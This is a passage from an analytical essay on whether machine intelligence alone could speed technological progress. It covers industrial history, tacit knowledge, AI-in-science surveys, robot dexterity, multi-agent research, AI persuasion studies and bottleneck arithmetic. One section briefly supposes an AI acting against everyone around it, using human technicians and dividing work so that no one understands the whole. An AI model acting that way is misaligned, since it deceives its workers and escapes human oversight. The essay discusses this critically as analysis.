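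This measure of skill, farm wages in the 1760s, access to markets and latitude together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment in 1831. Other things being equal, a county with 10 per cent more mechanics had about 21 per cent more of its men in textiles, and a county with 10 per cent higher wages had about 44 per cent fewer. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and lost the industry to the factories of West Yorkshire. Literacy, banks, water power and distance from coal explained little of the remaining variation, although the literacy figures came from convicts. Mechanical skill did not predict where people made shoes, clothes or food, which fits the theory because those trades were hardly mechanising.

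Metallurgy fits this pattern less well. Mechanics made no clear difference to the industry, which grew near coal, especially in three West Midlands counties where people had worked metal since at least the sixteenth century. Kelly and colleagues argue that metallurgy still depended on the traditional skills of forging and smelting. That is plausible, but their measure of mechanical skill doesn't test it.

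A more serious problem is that the census recorded what these men were doing in old age, not what they had learned as boys. Suppose two boys trained as blacksmiths in 1797, one in Lancashire and one in Sussex. The Lancashire boy might have spent his career repairing spinning machines and told the census he was a mechanic, while the Sussex boy went on shoeing horses. In that case, the textile industry created the mechanics rather than the reverse.

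To deal with this, the researchers looked at what watchmakers charged for an apprenticeship between 1750 and 1780, before most of the factories were built. Where there were many skilled metalworkers, masters had to compete for apprentices and charged less. The researchers then used only the differences in skill that these fees could predict. With this method, 1 per cent more mechanics went with 3.2 per cent more textile employment, compared with 2.1 per cent in the earlier estimate, but the margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 5.4 per cent.

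*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, doubts that the fees solve the problem. Fees depend on how many masters an area has, and trade or early industry could also have raised that number. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson think foreign trade was the real cause. In their account, the Atlantic trade in slaves and cotton brought raw materials and capital to the areas around ports such as Liverpool, and the resulting growth created work for artisans.

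Another rival explanation, from the economic historian Robert Allen, is that high British wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent machines that replaced workers. Within England, the machines spread where wages were low, which seems to count against this explanation. But Allen was comparing Britain with other countries, and a comparison of English counties can't show why Britain industrialised before France.

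So there is good evidence that mechanics and textile machinery went together, but weaker evidence that the mechanics came first. The study also doesn't separate manual skill from intelligence. A good millwright could forge and turn metal, but he also knew arithmetic and some geometry. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 mechanics and engineers and credited such people with the many small improvements that made the major inventions productive. Making those improvements took both dexterity and problem-solving.

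Kelly and colleagues credit the industrial revolution to the combination of people who knew things and people who could make things. They point out that India and China had superb craftsmen for centuries without an industrial revolution. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has argued that innovations keep following one another only when scientists can explain why they work, according to the Nobel organisation's page *Joel Mokyr* (2025).

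### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

British steelmaking was hard to reproduce abroad. In 1740 a clockmaker, Benjamin Huntsman, invented a way of making high-quality steel in crucibles. His competitors in Sheffield soon copied it, but French manufacturers never made consistently good steel, even though their government strongly encouraged them.

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among modern physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how American and then British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, which fires powerful pulses from carbon dioxide gas and was developed by a laboratory in Quebec. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, he reported that no scientist had succeeded using only written sources, and that everyone who built a working copy had learned something essential through personal contact. Talking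 to a "middle man" who hadn't built one didn't help.

Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser's circuit diagram included a large, heavy capacitor, which builders who had only the diagram put on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the laser's top electrode too long. A longer wire has more inductance, so the current rises more slowly (at a rate of *V*/*L*, where *V* is the voltage and *L* is the inductance), and this laser needs a very sudden discharge. People who had visited a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

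This example supports the idea of tacit knowledge less than it seems to, because Collins can explain the trick in a few sentences. The knowledge was unwritten, but it could have been written down. A physicist who suspected the wire could have calculated the effect, and a machine very good at electronics might have suspected it sooner. The laboratory in Quebec also got the laser to work, presumably by trial and error, although it had nobody to visit. Personal contact saved other laboratories from repeating that work, and they may have needed it only because they weren't willing to spend as long.

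Some techniques are harder to put into words. For years, Western physicists couldn't match a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating once set ringing. The Russians hung their crystals from silk thread greased with pig fat, but the exact method was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded only after its members had visited Moscow and a Russian colleague had come to Glasgow. Even so, the physicists learned the method in a few visits, a short delay compared with the years they had spent without it.

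### What the atomic bomb cost

Both sides often cite the Manhattan Project, because it put some of the world's best physicists to work on one problem. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, the management writer Gautam Mukunda cites the historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, the laboratory where the physicists designed the bomb, took about 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80 per cent went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that scientists alone could not have produced it.

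These figures are good evidence that a bomb design would have been useless without factories. They don't show that thought contributed only 4 per cent, because something essential can account for a small share of the cost. The split in spending also doesn't separate thinking from making. Los Alamos spent money on metalwork, explosives and experiments, while physicists and engineers had to invent most of the processes used in the plants.

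We also can't infer from a cost share how much money better thinking would have saved. Much of the Manhattan Project's uranium money went on a plant that separated the two kinds of uranium by pumping gas through porous barriers, which takes an enormous amount of electricity. Modern centrifuges do the same job with a few per cent of the power. The project's scientists tried centrifuges but couldn't make them work well enough in time. If the scientists at Los Alamos had worked for free, the project would have saved at most 4 per cent of its budget, whereas an idea that halved the cost of the plants would have saved 40 per cent. A superintelligent engineer might have found such an idea. But centrifuges need strong materials and very precise rotors, so the engineer would also have needed excellent machinists.

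Mukunda also recalls the race to build an aeroplane. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. He designed his aircraft to be stable, based on models that turned out not to scale up, and it fell into the Potomac in 1903. The Wrights made bicycles, and knew that a bicycle stays up because its rider constantly corrects it. They got their main idea from this experience, and chose their wings by cheaply testing as many as 200 shapes in a wind tunnel. But noticing that an aircraft could be like a bicycle also took very good reasoning, so the case is evidence for the importance of experiment, but not much evidence against the importance of intelligence.

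### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI has made it possible to see what happens when thinking becomes easier but laboratory work doesn't. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.

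Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. General-purpose models helped mainly with analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones with prediction and simulation.

But 44 per cent said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to a later stage over the past two years, and 41 per cent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Later stages aren't all laboratory work. Nearly a quarter of the researchers said physical experiments or data collection specifically were holding them up, and closer to a third did in the physical sciences and engineering, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

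Of those who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking its work, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

These are researchers' own estimates, and the company behind the report sells AI. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble that his team hadn't looked at how good the untested hypotheses were, and a long backlog of bad ones wouldn't show that science is short of laboratories.

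Suppose a laboratory can test four ideas a month and one idea in ten is right, so it makes 0.4 discoveries a month on average. If AI raises the number of new ideas from five a month to 20, the backlog grows by 16 a month instead of one, and the laboratory still makes 0.4 discoveries. If AI instead helps it pick ideas of which three in ten are right, it makes 1.2 discoveries a month with the same equipment and staff. The backlog therefore supports Kevin Kelly's claim that thought can't replace experiment, but it also makes good judgement about what to test more valuable.

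Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an encouraging case in which Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind AI system, chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the AI's three blocked the scarring. With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If the drugs had been divided at random, the AI would have had both of the effective ones 30 per cent of the time.

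José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before publishing the answer, he gave the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked his first. Google DeepMind claims that this would have saved his team years. It might have, but someone would still have had to test the idea, and Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because his laboratory had already done the work.

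A computer can check a formal mathematical proof almost immediately and at little cost. In biomedicine, by contrast, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026), a review that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The review reports that laboratories have confirmed several results from AI systems, but that examples of a full cycle, in which the system revises its hypothesis after the experiment, are still "often anecdotal".

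In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested more directly whether good advice can replace hands-on practice. They had 153 novices attempt biology work in a laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the trial's main measure. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and newer models may give better advice. Still, the result is what Polanyi would have predicted for people who had instructions but no apprenticeship.

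### Why hands are hard to automate

If advice isn't enough, an AI could try to do the work itself with robots. The difficulty starts with simply holding things. To lift a glass vial between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

*W*/(2*μ*)

where *W* is the vial's weight and *μ* measures how much friction there is between finger and glass. A vial of 60 grams weighs about 0.6 newtons. If it is dry and *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with 0.6 newtons. If it is wet and *μ* falls to 0.1, the force rises to 3 newtons, and squeezing much harder than necessary might break the glass. A camera can't measure friction, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. People feel the vial begin to slip and tighten their grip before they are aware of it.

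Several companies plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people working with their hands. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this won't make the robots dexterous, because video doesn't record what the hands feel. Human hands have about 17,000 sensors for light touch, and people whose fingertips are numb become very clumsy. Brooks adds that AI systems learned speech, images and text only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and process such data, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

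This is a strong argument against relying on video alone, but a weaker one for giving robots hands like ours. For about two decades, the most widely used surgical robots gave surgeons no sense of force, yet surgeons learned to stitch tissue with them by watching how it stretched. Their earlier experience of touch presumably helped them interpret what they saw. But the same instruments did far more under a surgeon's control than any software could make them do, which suggests that much of what robots lack is better control rather than better hands, and control is part of intelligence on the broad definition.

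Robots can also learn by practising. The company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its robots, which have simple grippers and rely mainly on cameras, could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the robots' work rate and roughly halved their failures. The company ran these tests itself, on a few tasks it had trained the robots to do. A laboratory technician does hundreds of tasks, including new ones, and handles more dangerous materials.

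Automated laboratories mostly avoid the problem of touch by changing the work. They keep liquids in standard plastic plates, and a machine moves a row of pipettes to preset positions. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions for such a laboratory and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

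Few experiments are so easy to standardise. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation so far covers "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, describes them as expensive, at an early stage and suitable for only some fields. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, which should give more scientists access.

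### Using human hands

An AI doesn't need robots if it can tell people what to do. Ngo points out that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, and the world already has many trained technicians who could do this. Watt also needed other people to build his engines.

Experiments still take time when an AI plans them and a technician carries them out. Suppose each experiment takes the technician four hours and the AI needs a minute to plan the next one. The technician can do two a day, so a series of 100 experiments, each of which depends on the last, takes 50 working days. Three shifts of technicians could finish it in about 17 days. A hundred technicians wouldn't be any faster, though they could run a hundred separate series at once. An AI that learned enough from each result to need only 20 experiments would finish in ten days with a single technician, so intelligence can save more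 time here than extra staff.

The need for manual skill also makes the AI dependent on people. Technicians can misunderstand instructions, leave for a better job, or refuse to go on once they realise what they are making. These risks are smaller for a company or government with a loyal workforce than for a machine acting against the wishes of everyone around it. Such a machine might divide the work so that no one understood the whole, but then nobody could use their own judgement to correct its mistakes.

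James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton had the best steam engine in the world but too few people who could build it. Rival firms and foreigners kept hiring their millwrights away, deliveries were late and many engines were unreliable. In 1791 Boulton begged the engineer John Rennie to lend him one man for nine days, and Rennie couldn't, because recruiters from Denmark and America had taken some of his best workmen.

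Boulton and Watt responded by making the work easier. They offered a standard range of engine sizes, kept spare parts in stock and divided production into detailed, separate jobs, as Kelly and colleagues describe. By the 1820s, Manchester toolmakers were building machines that shaped iron parts for other machines, which reduced the need for the skilled filing and fitting that had held back the early mills. An AI could try the same approach by redesigning experiments so that less skilled people or simple robots could do them. The change took about half a century in Britain. A better designer could surely have shortened that, but somebody would still have had to make the first machine tools by hand.

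## Whether AI systems can share knowledge, build on it and create

AI systems still do badly at most manual work, but they are very good with language. If technological progress comes mainly from sharing knowledge and having new ideas, AI might already have many of the abilities needed. It learns from human writing, and its developers can copy it exactly. It is less clear whether AI systems can build on what they work out or have good ideas of their own.

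### Learning from the written record

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that people should stop thinking of language models as minds. They compare the models with writing, print and markets, which all let people use what others know. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and leaves out other details. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text into a useful but incomplete summary. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

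Farrell and colleagues also claim that these models aren't intelligent agents and that more computing power won't make them agents. People and animals can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, and form new goals. A model reproduces the probabilities of the text it learned from, so they expect it to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in new ones. They accept that an artificial system could in principle do what people do.

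The comparison with print explains where models get their knowledge better than it explains what they can do with it. Unlike a book, a model can write a program, run it and fix the errors. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, so a model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it. The paper appeared in March 2025, and its reasons for doubting how well models handle new problems look weaker after the mathematical results of 2026.

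### How people and machines pass on what they know

People cannot copy skills directly from one another, so learning a craft may take years beside an expert. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and copying the file copies everything the model has learned. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about nine minutes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of copying among the advantages of digital minds. The paper adds that copies of one model can pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to their weights, which people also cannot do.

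Perfect copying improves nothing by itself, as in Henrich's formula, so new knowledge has to come from somewhere else. The weights also contain only what the model learned in training, so an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) usually has to pass on what it discovers while working by some means other than copying the weights.

| Method | Speed | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
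| Apprenticeship | Months or years | Skills that nobody can fully describe, with some loss in each copy |
| Human writing | Quick to copy, slow to read | What the writer can put into words |
| Copied weights | Minutes | Everything the model learned in training |
| Full record of an agent's work | Seconds to read | Everything the agent saw and did, unless the record is too long to read at once |
| Short note to another agent | Seconds to read | What the writer has understood and has room to say |

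Even a full record may not be enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues warn that a learner watching someone else's decisions can miss information it needs to make good decisions of its own.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much knowledge is lost when agents pass it on in short notes. Liu built 56 small computer games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and players have to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Liu compared a single agent that played each game eight times and remembered everything with a series of eight agents that played once each, leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so only the rules were worth passing on. A note of that length had enough room for the rules, since even the weakest model nearly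 always won with one written by the game's designer.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four games. Between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from remembering its history was lost when agents passed on notes. Agents that received the full record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not cause the loss.

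Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. A clue may make sense only alongside clues from later games, so an agent that has seen one game leaves it out of its note. Liu then let each agent read the full record of all earlier games before writing its note, but kept the 300-character limit. This recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it had been largest.

Liu based this experiment on one with human players, in which chains of people learned new video games about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. But the people had two attempts each and played different games, so the result doesn't show that people write better notes than models do. The 300-character limit is also artificial, though on long projects the full record can exceed what a model can read at once, and some summarising is then unavoidable.

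### Whether groups of agents build up knowledge

Some researchers have tried to produce cumulative culture among AI agents. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, had groups of small models solve mathematical problems, check one another's solutions, store the ones that passed and then train on them. The models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the test, and the checking contributed most. Unlike Henrich's villagers, who copy whoever seems most successful, the models copied only work that had passed a check. But they were solving standard test problems, so they were catching up with human knowledge rather than adding to it.

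In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to weaker agents that couldn't have built them alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found something similar in chimpanzees, which learned from others a skill they had failed to discover themselves. But cumulative culture also requires a long series of improvements, and the stronger agents in *GlossoGen* didn't need one to build a language.

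*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents need resources, live for a limited time and can leave texts behind. Later agents built on these texts. Some groups divided up the work and tried to set up governments. The agents had learned from human writing about societies, though, so they may have been imitating institutions rather than inventing them. The researchers also relied on another AI to interpret what happened.

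### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, each with the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, teams scored 39 to 70 per cent lower. A single agent has all the information in one place, while the members of a team have to condense what they know into messages.

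Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task. If this holds, communication between AIs matters less as each one becomes more capable. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that part of this pattern could appear even if teams made no difference. The gain from a team is its score minus the single agent's score, so a single agent that scores well by luck makes the gain look small.

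Suppose that teams are exactly as good as single agents. Let the single agents' true scores have a variance of *V*, and let luck add a variance of *E* to their measured scores. A graph of the gain against the measured score then has a slope of

−*E*/(*V* + *E*)

If *V* is 90 and *E* is 10, the slope is −0.1, and teams seem to become harmful just above the average score. A fair test needs a separate measure of each model's capability. This effect is much too small to explain the losses of up to 70 per cent in planning.

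Discussion can also make agents abandon correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model answered questions, then either debated their answers or reviewed their own separately. In one test, the share of questions that at least one copy got right fell from 75 to 73 per cent after debate but stayed the same after separate review. In another, it fell from 93 to 91 per cent after debate and rose to 94 after separate review. The differences are small, but the pattern resembles the result of the virus game, in which students who saw everyone's results settled too soon on the same idea.

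*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can do about as well as a team of agents while using much less computing. The approach stops working when the library contains too many similar skills, because the agent starts to confuse them.

### Whether AI answers are too alike

Copies of a model also have little to teach one another if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* estimates are equally accurate and their errors correlate at *r*. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging

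*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. If *r* is 0.1, a million estimates are worth about ten. The formula applies to pooling judgements and not to a search in which one lucky idea is enough, but a search also suffers if everyone looks in the same place.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that even models from different companies give much the same answers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

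Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and got different results. About 80 per cent of the answers about time mentioned a river and 14 per cent a weaver, but the models also compared it to pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer things. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

They also objected to Jiang and colleagues treating a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because answers to the same question share words and format. But the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some sameness remained.

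Neither team collected answers from people, who might well have also compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions made the answers more varied. This weakens Levy's hope that machines would need humans for their diversity, although varied metaphors don't guarantee varied approaches to a scientific problem.

### Debate inside a single model

A model might get some of the benefits of a group on its own. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these chains work like conversations between people with different views.

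The researchers gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, to another reasoning model, and to ordinary models that don't reason at length. A separate AI checked each chain of thought for signs of conversation. DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely than those of its ordinary counterpart to contain questions and answers, and about 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. These figures are adjusted for the greater length of its chains.

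Better models might write in this way without benefiting from it, so the researchers also tested the effect directly. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, an arithmetic game. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, the model's success rate rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction reduced the rate to 23.8 per cent.

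The researchers then trained a small model on Countdown and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, yet it began to question and contradict itself. A copy first trained on written dialogues learned faster than one first trained on monologues. Early in the Countdown training, the dialogue-trained copy was right 38 per cent of the time and the monologue-trained copy 28 per cent. The model with neither kind of earlier training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained copy.

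The main difficulty is that the study's definition of conversation includes ordinary self-correction. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, but someone doing a crossword alone might say the same. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, which should help in Countdown whether or not the checking is social. The AI judge estimated the number of speakers in transcripts of real debates fairly well, but every debate had at least two, so this doesn't show that it would count only one speaker when one person was thinking hard.

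Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether a chain of thought is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. That question matters less to the dispute over technology than the fact that members of a real group know different things. The voices in a chain of thought all draw on the same weights, so none can contribute a fact the model never learned, though they may help the model make better use of what it has learned. But if one machine can do alone what used to take a group, that supports Yudkowsky at least as much as it supports Henrich.

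### Whether an intelligence explosion would be social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that it is almost certainly wrong to expect a single mind to improve itself until it surpasses everyone. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence happened when individuals combined into new kinds of group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy as a whole.

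They expect the next leap to involve billions of people and even more AI agents, and to resemble the growth of a city. An agent with a hard problem might copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work and then combine the results. They want people to put as much effort into designing institutions for these agents as into the agents. They think large populations of agents will need rules like those of a court, which works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles.

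Their evidence from AI is mainly the study of societies of thought, which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also worked on. They write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. This claim is stronger than the study's results support. The researchers changed the conversational pattern in a small model playing an arithmetic game, but they had only statistical associations for the large models and harder problems.

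The historical argument doesn't depend on that study, but it doesn't show how fast a social intelligence explosion would be. The line between one machine and a society is also unclear. Genewein and colleagues count a system as a single superintelligence even if it consists of millions of copies. They imagine that the copies might be nearly identical and share everything, or that very different specialists might compete in something like a market. The first case is closer to Good's idea of machines that communicate so well that they act as one, while the second is close to what Evans and colleagues describe.

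### Persuasion

Communication also includes changing people's minds, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as part of intelligence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

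The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This slightly narrowed the gap between them and the AI, though the improvement could have been chance.

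The AI seems to have beaten some of the best human debaters by supplying more information in the same time. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Fundraisers normally rely on their voice and often their face, but here they could only use text. The results are strong evidence that AI can persuade strangers in writing, but they don't show that it could win people's loyalty over several years, as a successful politician has to.

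### New mathematics and open-ended research

The debating AI mostly used facts that people already knew. Mathematics is a better test of creativity, because a proof can be new and others can check it. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results from AI systems, including faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), a proof that solutions to certain equations of fluid flow can break down, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI produced in one batch.

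Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Experts have to check the other manuscripts, which is slow when there are hundreds. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that it states the theorem they had in mind and decide whether the theorem is useful enough to count as creative.

The claim that AI can't have new ideas in mathematics is now hard to defend. But mathematics is unusually well suited to a machine that makes many attempts, because a computer can pick out the proof that works.

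Genewein and colleagues also mention an AI that rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks. This was impressive engineering, but people had already decided what the program should do.

Open-ended research requires deciding which questions are worth asking and what unclear results mean, and a computer can't check those decisions the way it checks a proof. Researchers could test how well AI makes them by asking reviewers to judge a mix of papers by people and AI systems without knowing which are which.

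## Whether very high machine intelligence would be decisive

Suppose an AI passed that test and chose research questions better than any person. It would greatly speed up technological progress only if thinking takes up much of the time research takes, or if better thinking can shorten the other work. Even then, the AI would need more than faster progress to gain power over everyone else.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

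Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, while experiments, building and waiting take up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project runs

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it. If thinking takes 60 per cent of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the project needs 0.4 + 0.006 of the old time, so it runs about 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the results for other shares.

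| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time at all | Thinking 100 times faster and experiments take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 | 17 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 67 |

Halving the experimental time helps more than making an already fast thinker infinitely fast, unless the project is nearly all thinking. This fits what AI has achieved so far, since mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table and most of biology higher up.

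The formula leaves out several things that could make progress faster. It gives the time one project takes and ignores how many projects laboratories can run at once. Simulation moves work from the slow share to the fast one. If the 60 per cent project could do half of its experimental work on a computer at 100 times the speed, it would run 4.8 times as fast. A new method can also remove a step, as when a biologist looks up a predicted protein structure instead of spending months measuring it. The formula also leaves out any extra time people may have to spend checking the AI's work, which would slow progress.

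Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI will make the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it at least ten times shorter. James Watson and Francis Crick, for instance, needed about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the data existed. But Smith also writes that the theory part of the cycle is typically short. If so, speeding it up saves little time.

His point about training is stronger. Human scientists take decades to reach the frontier of their field, and that time doesn't appear in any project's schedule. An AI can take in the whole literature quickly, and its owners can run more copies whenever they have the chips. Smith describes an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents studied how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months to a year for the same analysis. The project produced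 leads for further experiments, which add to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence as economists think about labour or land. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots achieves little once it has run out of planes. He asks what plays the part of the planes when intelligence is abundant, and lists five limits:

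- Experiments and machines take time, and so do living things.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well, however clever the forecaster.
- Laws, habits and opposition slow people down.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

Amodei thinks these limits would constrain a superior intelligence heavily at first, but that it would gradually find ways around most of them. He rejects the idea that it would overcome them immediately. He finds it equally implausible that it would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. He forecasts that AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

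Under the formula, a project that is 60 per cent thinking can run ten times as fast only if its experimental time falls by at least three quarters, even if the thinking takes no time. To meet that forecast, biologists would have to cut experimental time by that much or run many more projects at once. Neither is impossible, but both depend on equipment, staff and permission as well as ideas. Nobody can be confident that a much better mind would find no way round these limits, as people who expect more than Amodei does point out. This makes his figure uncertain, but it is not a reason to raise it.

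Amodei also expected in 2024 that AI would help build better AI, but that diminishing returns would make this matter less than people imagine. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he keeps his earlier definition of powerful AI as AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. By then he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

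### Clinical trials and permission

Medicine is a hard test of Amodei's forecast. Teslo (2026) writes in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. If the laboratory work before the trials takes another five years, an AI that did it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven, a speedup of only 1.7 times.

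Teslo also cites "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades, even as scientific tools became far more powerful. Better knowledge still seems to have helped somewhat. Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the past decade, partly because genetics helps companies predict which drugs will work, and partly because they have turned to cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

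Intelligence may help most in predicting which drugs will work. With better predictions, companies could get more drugs from the same number of trials, although patients would still wait seven years for each one. Amodei's forecast is about the number of discoveries and Teslo's figure is about the wait, so they conflict less than they appear to.

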